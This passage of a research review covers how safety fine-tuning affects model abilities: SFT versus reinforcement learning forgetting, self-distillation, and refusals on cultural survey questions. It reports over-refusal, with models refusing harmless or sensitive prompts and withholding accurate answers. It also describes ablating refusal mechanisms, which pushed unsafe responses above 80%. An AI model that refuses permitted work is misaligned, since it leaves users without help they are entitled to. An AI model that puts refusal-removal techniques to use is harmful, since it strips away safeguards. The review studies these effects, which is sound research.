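and the layer's output on the reference examples stays exactly the same, however large Δ is. Squared terms do no harm here. In practice, real inputs use nearly every direction at least slightly, so the researchers treat the weakest directions as if they were unused, and the guarantee becomes approximate.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the share of harmful responses on the HarmBench test fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while MMLU stayed at 71.7 and a mathematics score moved from 74.8 to 75.1. Llama 3 8B lost slightly more general ability, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. These figures are averages over three runs, so they are more reliable than single results. The usual KL penalty also protected general abilities, but it lost much of the safety gain. It was also slower, taking 108 seconds a step on Llama, compared with 85 for the projection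 and 81 for training with no protection.

When Niu and colleagues increased the reference set from 500 examples to 2,000, general ability improved but safety declined, because a larger set leaves fewer directions in which the model can learn to be safe. A reference set that mixed everyday questions, code and mathematics protected ability better than any one of them alone. However, none of their seven ability tests requires recalling obscure facts without answer options, so they could have missed a loss like the one on SimpleQA.

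### Do refusals and false answers share attention heads?

If refusal and factual recall depend on the same parts of a network, strengthening one could disturb the other. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts among the attention heads of Llama 3 8B. Each layer of the model has many attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the one the model is processing.

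They switched off one head at a time and measured how much less probable the right and the wrong answer to a question became. The score of a head is

C = I_wrong − I_right

where each I is the drop in the logarithm of an answer's probability. Suppose that switching off a head lowers the logarithm by 0.5 for the wrong answer and by 0.1 for the right one. Then C is 0.4, and the head favours the wrong answer. The researchers used 800 questions from TruthfulQA, each with a true and a false option labelled A and B. They then repeated the procedure with 157 harmful requests, where the options were a refusal and a harmful reply, to find the heads that favour refusing.

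Mahmoud and colleagues report a "notable overlap" between the heads that favour false answers and those that favour refusals, but they don't say how many heads overlap or how many would by chance. When they suppressed the contribution of the 20 strongest shared heads, the model complied with many more harmful requests. This is good evidence that these heads support refusals, but weaker evidence that they store anything about facts. In both searches the model had to choose between A and B, so heads that merely help it pick a letter could turn up in both. Running the search on an unrelated choice between two options would test this.

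In another experiment, they trained a small addition to the model on false answers, which gave them a direction inside the network that they could push the model along or away from. Pushing away from falsehood raised accuracy on TruthfulQA and weakened refusals:

| Strength of the push towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe responses on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% |
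| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% |

Two published methods for making models more truthful also weakened refusals. But a strong enough change in almost any direction may disrupt a trained behaviour, so it would have been useful to compare these methods with an equally strong change in a random direction.

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that overly aggressive alignment can suppress a model's knowledge. In their experiments, however, they made the model more truthful and found that its refusals weakened. They did not test whether training it to refuse more reduces its recall. TruthfulQA also tests for common misconceptions more than for memory.

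Still, SimpleQA results could help distinguish shared heads from simple withholding. If refusal training strengthens heads that also favour false answers, the model should give more wrong answers. If the training only makes the model more reluctant to answer, the lost points should come from questions it did not attempt. SimpleQA's grader already sorts replies into these categories, so computing the scores that Sun and colleagues published also produces the counts needed to tell the two explanations apart.

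## Science and tool-use training: does supervised fine-tuning itself cause forgetting?

Some models lost much of their general ability when fine-tuned on refusals, while others lost almost none. The refusals themselves may have little to do with the loss, because researchers who fine-tune models on chemistry questions or on calls to software tools have seen other abilities collapse in the same way. Since 2025 these researchers have disagreed about the cause. Some attribute the loss to supervised fine-tuning itself, because it trains a model on text that the model did not write, and others to the learning rate and similar settings. If the settings are the cause, developers could avoid much of the alignment tax without new data or a new training method.

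### Less forgetting with reinforcement learning

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model, three skills: mathematics, chemistry and choosing the right call to a software tool. For supervised fine-tuning, larger models supplied the worked answers in mathematics and chemistry. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote 64 answers to each prompt and received a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for the rest. They measured forgetting with six tests of abilities the model already had, including MMLU, HellaSwag and IFEval.

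The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning a new skill and keeping older ones. Scores on the older skills hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell with SFT. The drop was steepest when the new skill was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

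Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a similar gap with other tasks. They trained models to follow precise instructions (IFEval), answer MMLU questions and play Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell gives the gain on the new task, then the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

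| Model | New task | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Llama lost 38.5 points on other tasks after training on ordinary exam questions. That is more than the 31 points s1.1-32B lost after training on 1,000 refusals, although the tests differed. Narrow training can evidently cause a loss this large even when the training data has no safety content.

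### Measuring how far a model has moved

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best they found was KL divergence, measured on prompts from the new task. For an original model π₀, a trained model π and a prompt x, it is

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) log( π₀(y | x) / π(y | x) )

where the sum runs over every possible answer y. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability. It grows when the trained model gives a low probability to answers that used to be likely.

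One of their experiments used a small network that looks at a handwritten digit and must say whether it is even or odd. The network responds with a digit, and any even digit counts as correct for an even image. Suppose that the network sees an even digit and that only three responses are possible. These probabilities are invented:

| | "4" | "0" | "7" | Chance of a correct response | KL from the original |
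|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 60% | 0 |
| Network A | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 96% | 0.64 |
| Network B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 96% | 1.96 |

For network A, the three terms are 0.5 log(0.5/0.8), 0.1 log(0.1/0.16) and 0.4 log(0.4/0.04), or −0.235, −0.047 and 0.921, which add up to 0.64. Networks A and B are equally accurate, but B is three times as far from the original because it moved nearly all its probability to a response that used to be rare.

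The order of the two models matters. InstructGPT's KL penalty averages over the new model's answers, while this measure averages over the original model's.

In the digit experiment, KL divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the networks lost of their older skill, recognizing items of clothing. The size of the weight changes accounted for at most 58%, and changes in internal activity for 55%. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. A developer can measure KL divergence without knowing which older abilities are at risk, so it would be useful for safety training if the relationship holds there.

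Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether SFT with better labels could avoid forgetting. For each image, they calculated the set of correct responses closest to what the original network produced and used those as the SFT targets. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning matched that method's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. So even on this account, SFT need not cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning, because the amount depends on which of the many acceptable answers it teaches.

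### Why a model's own answers move it less

Training is on-policy when the model learns from answers produced by its current version, and off-policy when the answers come from people, another model or an earlier version. Reinforcement learning of the kind described here is on-policy, while ordinary SFT is off-policy.

In the digit example, the original network outputs "4" five times in ten, "0" once and "7" four times. Rewarding its correct responses strengthens "4" and "0" roughly in proportion to how often they occur, so the ratio between them stays at about five to one and the result resembles network A. In one of the SFT runs, the researchers labelled every even digit "0", which moves the network towards network B.

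There is a short proof that keeping the original proportions is the smallest possible move, if one measures KL with the new model first. Let S be the set of correct answers and P(S) the probability that the original model gives a correct one. For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₀(· | S)) − log P(S)

Here π₀(· | S) is the original model restricted to correct answers, with their relative probabilities unchanged. The last term doesn't depend on q, so the distance is smallest when the first term is zero, which happens only if q equals that restricted distribution. In the example, P(S) is 0.6 and the smallest distance is −log 0.6 = 0.51. Always answering "0" would give a distance of −log 0.1 = 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning ends at the closest fully correct model, but only under assumptions that neural networks don't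 generally satisfy.

Both groups tried to rule out other differences between reinforcement learning and SFT that might explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. The usual reinforcement learning algorithm makes wrong answers less probable, but when Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model only on its own correct answers, it still forgot little. An off-policy method that did use wrong answers caused forgetting similar to SFT's. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from their reinforcement learning, and forgetting stayed about the same except in Llama models trained on IFEval.

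SFT on a model's own answers apparently limits forgetting only if the answers are updated during training. When Chen and colleagues collected each model's answers to the training questions once, before training, and applied SFT to the correct ones, forgetting remained severe. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own MMLU answers, compared with 28.9 after training on the larger model's answers. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the loss to little or nothing.

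Familiar text alone didn't protect the small Llama model, which makes variety a somewhat more plausible reason that Xie and colleagues' rewritten safety data did less damage. But the Llama model was trained at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, which is high enough to do damage with almost any data.

### Cases that KL does not explain

In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Reinforcement learning led to low KL and little forgetting, but KL did not predict which of the two kinds of SFT caused more forgetting. When the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on MMLU using its own old answers, it had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When it was trained on the larger model's answers, it had a higher KL of 9.2 but lost 11.9 points.

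Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, looked for an explanation inside the network. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with SFT, then trained the resulting model further with reinforcement learning. They then replaced attention heads' activity on one chemistry question with their activity on an altered version, such as one about a different molecule, and searched for a small set of heads whose replacement changed the answer to fit the altered version.

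The original model's set contained 297 heads, just over half of its total. The SFT model's set included about 52% of those 297, and the reinforcement learning model's set included about 68%. The reinforcement learning model also kept more of its older abilities, even though its KL from the original was larger than the SFT model's, which would have predicted more forgetting.

This isn't a clean counterexample to *RL's Razor*, because Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on tests of older abilities rather than on the new task. Their evidence for the preserved-heads explanation is also weaker than it looks. The SFT model's set contained 46% of all heads, so a random set of that size would include about 46% of the original ones, only slightly below the measured 52%. The heads were also identified using chemistry questions, so their survival doesn't directly show that the mechanisms behind older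 skills survived. And since reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, it may have repaired damage rather than avoided it.

### Self-distillation

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and a developer may have only examples of good ones. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to learn from such examples on-policy. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning, uses one model in two roles:

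1. The "teacher" sees the question together with an expert's answer, and a request to respond in its own way.
2. The "student" sees only the question and writes an answer.
3. At each token of the student's answer, the method compares the probabilities that teacher and student give to the next token.
4. Training changes the student's weights to reduce the KL divergence between the two.

The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's. The expert's answer therefore influences training, but the model never has to imitate its wording.

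Self-distillation only works if the model can make good use of an example in its prompt. Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the tool-use problems without help and all of them when it saw the expert's answer. With the example in the prompt, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT. Models trained with self-distillation learned chemistry, tool use and medical reasoning better than those trained with SFT, with little loss elsewhere. But a 3-billion-parameter model learned less chemistry from self-distillation than from SFT, presumably because it was a poor teacher. Self-distillation also needed about 2.5 times as much compute as SFT and took four times as long.

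In another experiment, which is relevant to short refusals, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model on medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT shortened its responses by 29% and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation shortened them by 9% and raised accuracy to 43.7%. Training on brief answers can make a reasoning model reason less, even when the answers are correct and harmless.

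For every method in the main comparison, the researchers tried several settings and kept the one that scored best on the new task. They didn't consider how much each setting made the model forget.

### The same training with smaller steps

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reran the tool-use experiment and changed two settings of SFT, the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples averaged before each adjustment to the weights). With about 4,000 examples and two passes, a batch size of 64 gives roughly 130 adjustments, and 16 gives roughly 500.

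| Qwen2.5-7B | Tool use | Six older abilities, average | IFEval | Coding | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.2 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
| SFT, rate 5 × 10⁻⁵, batch 64 | 67.4 | 54.3 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 70.5 |
| SFT, rate 10⁻⁵, batch 16 | 66.3 | 63.5 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 71.6 |
| Self-distillation, rate 10⁻⁵, batch 64 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 69.1 | 65.4 | 71.6 |

With smaller steps, SFT scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but retained 9.27 points more of the older abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. A researcher who looked only at the new task would have chosen the larger steps, which did more damage to the older abilities, because of that one question.

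The results of Chen and colleagues' MMLU experiment changed even more when Joshi and colleagues lowered the learning rate and batch size. They first reproduced heavy forgetting in Llama 3.1 8B, which gained 9.3 points on MMLU and lost 33.0 on other tests. With a fifth of the learning rate and an eighth of the batch size, the model gained 12.1 points on MMLU and 0.55 on the other tests, which was as good as reinforcement learning. On IFEval, the lower learning rate and smaller batch size cut the loss on other tests from 25.9 points to 1.6, but also cut the gain from 22.6 to 18.2. Reinforcement learning gained 21.4 points on IFEval and lost 2.0 on other tests.

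A 1-billion-parameter model still did better with reinforcement learning on MMLU. It gained 8.7 points and lost 0.1, compared with a gain of 6.2 and a loss of 2.7 under the gentler SFT.

Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate themselves, and found that the model forgot less but couldn't reach the same score on the new task, even after ten passes. Smaller batches may be why Joshi and colleagues succeeded, since they allow many more adjustments in each pass. Nor was the general point new. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, had already reported that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces forgetting at similar performance on the new task. (They are not the group that averaged weights after RLHF.)

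These reruns refute the idea that a model must learn from its own outputs to keep its older abilities. They don't rule out the KL account, because smaller steps may work by keeping the model closer to the original. Joshi and colleagues don't report KL, so nobody can check this from their results.

They also didn't rerun the comparison in *RL's Razor*, where the forgetting is harder to attribute to poorly chosen settings. *RL's Razor* tried SFT with learning rates from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ and batch sizes from 16 to 128, including the settings that worked well on tool use, but still found substantial forgetting in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at high chemistry scores. Joshi and colleagues trained a model of that size on the same chemistry collection, gained 34.6 points and lost only 1.4. They also had trouble reproducing the amount of forgetting reported for SFT in the self-distillation experiments,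 and say they don't know why.

A lower learning rate doesn't always reduce forgetting. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), one pass of training on reasoning lowered Qwen3-14B-Base's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 64.2% to 54.3% at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and to 40.5% at 10⁻⁵. The model had not yet been trained for chat, so its ability to follow instructions may have been less stable to begin with. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports that general abilities fell by an average of 33.2 points after SFT.

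### Choosing settings for retention

Joshi and colleagues propose choosing settings by the sum of two changes:

U = (change on the new task) + (average change in older abilities)

In the chemistry experiment, the SFT settings with the best new-task score gained 36.8 points in chemistry and lost 8.5 on everything else, so U was 28.3. Another choice of settings gained 34.6 and lost 1.4, for a U of 33.2. U weights a point of chemistry and a point of everything else equally, which is a value judgment. A developer could instead set a limit on the loss and take the largest gain within it.

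On-policy training kept an advantage on the third task, questions from the US bar exam. By the same rule, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Most of the difference in loss came from written tests. The mathematics score fell from 72.3 to 52.9 after SFT, but only to 70.0 after self-distillation. When the loss was limited to three points, SFT gained at most 7.3 points and self-distillation 18.5. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates, although poorly chosen settings still caused damage.

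Testing every setting on every older ability takes a lot of compute, so Joshi and colleagues looked for shortcuts. Three tests (MMLU, mathematics and the refusal of harmful prompts) led to the same choice of settings as all nine categories in their full set. They also suggest starting with the smallest batch size and using a binary search for the learning rate, going lower whenever the model loses more than two points and higher otherwise. On the 7-billion-parameter model, this search tried 4 of 21 combinations and found the best one for chemistry and tool use, and one 2.7 points worse than the best for the bar exam. They couldn't find a warning sign in the training itself, as neither the size of the weight changes nor the loss on the new task distinguished the runs that caused severe forgetting.

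Most of the forgetting occurred on tests that require a written response. At the highest learning rate, scores on those tests fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on tests with fixed answer choices fell by 3 to 8. Joshi and colleagues suggest converting the written tests to multiple choice to learn whether the models lost the knowledge or only had trouble expressing it. The pattern looks more like suppression than erasure, but instruction-following and coding are skills, and a model can lose a skill but keep its factual knowledge.

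### A prediction for refusal training

None of these four disputed comparisons involved training a model to refuse, so applying them to safety training is an inference. A developer could easily test it by training two copies of a reasoning model on refusals, one at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, as Huang and colleagues did, and the other at 10⁻⁵ or less with smaller batches. If the results carry over, both copies should refuse harmful requests about equally often, but the first should lose much more of its mathematics and coding ability. If the second loses just as much by the time it refuses reliably, the refusals themselves, or the fixed thought in front of them, are causing the loss.

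Refusal may be one of the easier behaviors to teach with little change to the model, since Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught it by changing each weight matrix in a single direction. But a low learning rate doesn't prevent every loss. Sun and colleagues used a far lower rate than Huang and colleagues, and SimpleQA scores still fell sharply. Smaller steps can protect abilities that the new task disturbs by accident, but they can't separate wanted refusals from unwanted ones. Choosing training settings that preserve existing abilities would therefore help judgment only if the developer counts answering harmless requests as one of those abilities.

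In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied self-distillation directly to safety. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that is given an instruction to refuse with each harmful prompt and an instruction to be helpful with each harmless one. For comparison, they followed *ThinkSafe* by having each model write safe answers in advance and then applying SFT to those answers. Both methods used the same source of prompts and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Reasoning is the average score on five tests of mathematics, science and coding, and WildBenign is a set of harmless prompts.

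| Model | Reasoning: before / SFT / on-policy | XSTest harmless prompts refused: SFT / on-policy | WildBenign prompts refused: SFT / on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 | 5.1 / 5.2 | 24.4 / 7.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 | 1.6 / 2.9 | 7.6 / 20.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 | 1.3 / 1.1 | 14.9 / 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 | 0.8 / 3.9 | 27.0 / 8.7 |
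| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 | 1.3 / 0.0 | 14.6 / 8.1 |

SFT lowered reasoning scores by an average of 3.5 points, and the on-policy method lowered them by 0.4. Even the SFT loss is much smaller than the 31 points in *Safety Tax*, as predicted, though Fu and colleagues' training data also contained harmless prompts and varied reasoning. They attribute the gap between SFT and the on-policy method to on-policy training, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect because the two methods also used different loss functions. The comparison also used only one learning rate, so the objection that Joshi and colleagues raise against the earlier work applies here too.

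Fu and colleagues offer a reason why SFT might be wasteful here. When they compared the smallest model with a copy instructed to be safe, the two differed mainly in the first ten tokens of a response, where the model starts to comply or refuse. SFT gives later tokens the same weight as these. *EOPSA* (2026) reports that about 8% of tokens carry 80% of the training signal in this kind of self-distillation, and that training on only about 2% of tokens preserved reasoning better than training on all of them.

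The effect on overrefusal was less consistent than the effect on reasoning. Before safety training, no model refused more than 0.5% of the harmless prompts in WildBenign. The on-policy method led to fewer of these refusals than SFT in four models, but nearly three times as many in Qwen3-1.7B. After on-policy training, that model refused a fifth of the harmless prompts, although its reasoning average was slightly higher than before safety training.

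## Survey questions on culture and on minds: knowledge kept but not stated

Survey questions make it easier to tell whether fine-tuning has erased a model's knowledge or only suppressed it. The answer is usually a number on a short scale, so researchers can measure the probability a model assigns to each number even when it refuses to answer. They can then compare those probabilities with people's survey answers.

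### Reading the answer behind a refusal

*I Am Aligned, But With Whom?* (Zahraei and Asgari, 2025) took this approach to the Middle East and North Africa. Its current, much larger version, *The Alignment Veto*, tests 26 models on 864 questions about 16 countries. The questions come from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, and the models range from pretrained ones with no chat training to OpenAI's GPT-5.

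A question about values has no generally correct answer, but how Moroccans answer it on average is a matter of fact. The researchers asked the model for such facts in two ways. In persona prompts, they told the model to imagine being an average Moroccan and then asked it the question. In observer prompts, they asked the model how an average Moroccan would respond.

The researchers classed 29 questions as highly sensitive, on subjects such as homosexuality, domestic violence, religious tolerance and the status of women. With persona prompts, the models refused 24.1% of these on average. Their refusal rate was on average 7.3 percentage points higher for sensitive questions than for neutral ones, and 21 of the 26 models refused sensitive questions more often. Zahraei and Asgari call this difference a "safety tax", a term Huang and colleagues used for lost reasoning ability.

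To measure accuracy, they score an answer a against the survey average h:

score = 1 − |a − h| / (highest option − lowest option)

In one survey question, Moroccans rated how justifiable violence against other people is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and their average was 2.8. Google's Gemma 3 27B refused to answer as a Moroccan, but gave 3 when asked how an average Moroccan would respond. That answer scores 1 − 0.2/9 = 0.98.

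A refusal contains no answer to score, so the researchers estimate one from the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options as the first token of its reply. They rescale these probabilities to add up to 1 and calculate the average answer. In an invented example, a model refuses the Moroccan question, and its rescaled probabilities are 50% for option 1, 30% for option 3 and 20% for option 5. The average is 2.4, which scores 1 − 0.4/9 = 0.96.

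Scores of this kind look high even for a model with no relevant knowledge. A model that gives all ten options equal weight averages 5.5, which scores 0.70 on the Moroccan question. On a four-point question with a survey average of 3, equal weights score 0.83, and they never score below 0.5 on any question. A model can also get full marks for the wrong reason. If it gave 80% to "never justifiable" and 20% to "always justifiable", it would average 2.8, exactly matching the Moroccan average.

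These first-token probabilities are also hard to interpret when a model refuses. When the models answered, their most probable option matched the written answer 92.5% of the time, but a refusal contains no answer to compare. *My Answer is C* (2024), which used questions from American opinion surveys, found that first-token probabilities do not match the written answers of chat models. *Look at the Text* (2024) describes a model that refused all 895 questions in one subject for safety reasons, and concludes that first-token scores are especially unreliable on sensitive topics.

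### A small advantage for the withheld answers

On the 29 sensitive questions, the leanings that models withheld scored higher than the answers they gave (0.718 against 0.690), and this held in 19 of the 26 models. If safety training had erased what the models knew about these subjects, their leanings should fit worst where they refuse, so this result favours suppression.

The difference is small, however, at about a twelfth of a point on a four-point scale or a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. When Zahraei and Asgari compared refused and answered cases of the same question, the average gap was 0.025 (p = 0.025). How a question labels its options matters far more. Reversing the option numbers for one model, a version of Tulu 3 8B, moved its score on a question by an average of 0.147. The changes went in both directions, so they should partly cancel out in an average, but there are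 only 29 questions to average over.

The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on the 222 questions that three language models rated most sensitive out of all 864. These included all of the original 29. The average gap disappeared (−0.000, p = 0.994). Zahraei and Asgari take this to mean that the effect is specific to the subjects that safety training targets most directly. They may be right, but if the gap on the original 29 arose by chance, it would also disappear in a larger set.

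Another measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares the full distribution of a model's probabilities with the distribution of people's answers, and is zero when the two are identical. By this measure, withheld leanings were closer to the survey on both sets, by 0.061 on the 29 questions and 0.028 on the 222.

Models could produce both results without any hidden knowledge if they are less certain when they refuse. Survey respondents disagree with each other, so a leaning spread over several options tends to resemble their answers more than one concentrated on a single option. The average of a spread-out leaning also moves towards the middle of the scale, where very large errors are impossible. Comparing the withheld leanings with an even spread over the options would show how much of the advantage uncertainty can explain.

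A test of country names gives some reason to take this explanation seriously. The researchers checked whether a model's withheld leaning about a country favoured that country's most common answer over the most common answers elsewhere. For most models, it did so only slightly or not at all. Even when models answered in English, they gave the same response for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 46.5% of the questions. The models are therefore withholding, at best, knowledge that is mostly about the region, with little about each country.

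Errors in labelling refusals do not explain the result. Three people reviewed 500 replies that an automatic judge had labelled as refusals, and found a real answer in 136 of them. Some of these replies said the model had no survey data and then offered a number anyway. Excluding replies suspected of being mislabelled raised the gap on the 29 questions from 0.025 to 0.030. Counting them as answers lowered the average excess of refusals on sensitive questions from 7.3 points to 6.2.

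### Which stage of training adds the refusals

The developers of Olmo 3 released the model after each stage of training, so Zahraei and Asgari could see when refusals appeared. The table gives results for the 32-billion-parameter version on the sensitive questions, with persona prompts.

| Stage | Refused | Score on the questions it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 20.5% | 0.477 |
| After SFT | 9.3% | 0.599 |
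| After preference optimization | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| After reinforcement learning | 35.7% | 0.667 |

SFT more than halved the refusals. The pretrained model had no chat training, so its "refusals" were probably mostly text that didn't answer the question. After SFT, refusals doubled with preference optimization and nearly doubled again with reinforcement learning, while accuracy on the answered questions rose and then stayed level.

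Accuracy could rise because a more cautious model stops answering the questions it gets wrong. To control for this, the researchers scored the 7-billion-parameter version only on cases it answered at all four stages. The score still rose, from 0.513 in the pretrained model to 0.581 after preference optimization.

The early rise may have little to do with culture. Picking options at random would earn at least 0.5 on average, and the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model scored less than that, so SFT may mainly have taught it to answer survey questions at all. The later figures are better evidence on whether training erased knowledge, because the model had already learned the format. Between SFT and the end of training, refusals rose by 26 points and the score rose by 0.068.

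Zahraei and Asgari conclude that preference optimization installs a "gate" that blocks accurate answers. Their figures for this model only partly fit this description, because reinforcement learning raised refusals by 17 points and preference optimization by nine. SFT can also produce the behaviour. In two of the 15 examples they print, a model that had received only SFT refuses a persona prompt and then answers the observer version accurately.

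Their internal evidence about the stage has a similar gap. In the final version of Tulu 3 8B, they found a pattern of activity that appeared for 28.6% of sensitive items, fewer than 0.4% of moderately sensitive ones and no neutral ones. Removing it changed the answers predicted from the model's internal activity on sensitive questions but not on neutral ones. Removing a similar pattern from the version from just after preference optimization had about the same effect. They take this as evidence that preference optimization created the pattern, but they did not run the removal test on the SFT version, where it may already have existed. The equivalent test had no reliable effect in Olmo 3 or Llama.

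A developer whose finished model refuses too much therefore can't assume that the supervised data caused it. But Olmo 3's SFT covered a wide range of tasks, so its low refusal rate doesn't show that narrow SFT avoids over-refusal. When López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model only on refusals of political manipulation, that stage alone made it refuse most harmless prompts on XSTest.

Finished models don't inevitably refuse more often on sensitive topics. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than neutral ones, and scored 0.756 on the sensitive ones with observer prompts.

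### Suppressed answers and wrong beliefs

Refusal rates and accuracy together suggest different problems for different questions. Zahraei and Asgari divide the 29 sensitive questions as follows:

| Type | Questions | What the models do |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 11 | Often refuse, but are accurate when they answer |
| Wrong beliefs | 9 | Usually answer, but inaccurately |
| No problem | 9 | Usually answer, and accurately |

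Most of the nine questions with wrong beliefs concern equality between men and women. A belief counts as wrong if it misstates what people in the region say. Removing every refusal would not correct these errors.

The boundary between often and rarely refused questions is fairly robust, because a statistical method that grouped the questions without a preset cutoff put all 11 suppression questions in its high-refusal groups. The researchers chose the accuracy boundary themselves, and the averages by subject show how much the classification depends on that choice. Models refused questions about homosexuality and related subjects 42% of the time and scored 0.58 when they answered. They refused questions about equality between men and women 22% of the time and also scored 0.58 when they answered. Yet the researchers describe the models' answers as reasonably accurate for the first group and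 bad for the second.

Changing the prompt gives better evidence for suppression. An observer prompt can't add facts to a model's weights, but it lowered refusals of sensitive questions from 24.1% to 17.6%. It also raised the chat models' scores on those questions by 0.030, compared with less than 0.005 on neutral ones, while pretrained models gained essentially nothing.

This led to a further prediction that, if observer prompts release accurate answers the models were withholding, the remaining refusals should conceal less accurate leanings. The researchers found that with persona prompts, withheld leanings were closer to the survey results than the answers given, but with observer prompts they were further away. Neutral and moderately sensitive questions showed no such reversal. Uncertainty alone would not obviously produce this, so the reversal is better evidence of suppression than the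 small gap in scores.

Observer prompts brought the models closer to each country's average opinion but made them worse at reproducing the disagreement within the country. Jensen-Shannon divergence from the survey rose from 0.435 to 0.451.

Zahraei and Asgari also changed the models' internal activity during text generation. In Tulu 3 8B, they took sensitive questions that the model answered for one country and refused for another. Copying internal activity from the answered case into the refused case produced an answer in 42 of 48 pairs, while copying in the other direction produced a refusal in only 7. Changing internal activity can therefore reverse the decision without any retraining. But the 48 pairs come from only eight questions, and an answer counted as a success whether or not it fitted the country in the refused case. The copied activity might have carried over the other country's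 answer.

Weakening or strengthening the refusal mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B moved its refusal rate between 0% and 100%. Most of that range came from making the model refuse questions it would normally answer, because without intervention it refused only three of the 20 test items (15%).

Some of the knowledge may also have been erased. The researchers trained probes to read differences between countries from the models' internal activity, after removing differences between questions. The probes explained 6% to 14% of the variation in the early layers, but in the last layers they did worse than always guessing the average. The researchers describe this as the cultural information being inverted, but it could also have become unreadable to that kind of probe.

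All seven models in the probing experiment had already received chat training, so the experiment can't show that training caused the failure. *Represented but misread* (2026) does compare six pretrained models with their finished versions, and it follows three of the six through the stages of training. It argues that training after pretraining changes how models read out what they represent.

### Minds in animals, machines and mountains

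Safety training can also change what a model says when it does answer. Developers try to stop chat models from claiming to be conscious, partly because such claims can reinforce delusions in some users. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) investigated whether safety training also makes models deny that other things have minds.

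They tested Llama 3 8B and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, first as released and then after switching off the refusal mechanism, which normally stops the models from helping with crimes and other harmful projects. With it off, the share of unsafe responses to a standard set of harmful requests rose from 2 or 3% to more than 80%. The researchers had identified the mechanism using harmful requests, almost none of which treated the model as having feelings or consciousness, so any effect on questions about minds was a side effect.

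The models then rated, from 0 to 10, the extent to which various things have minds. The questions included whether a cheetah experiences emotions, whether a car has free will and whether the wind has intentions. Switching the mechanism off raised the ratings by 1.6 points for animals, 2.1 for technology, and 2.3 for both chatbots and natural things such as mountains. Ratings for humans rose by 0.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

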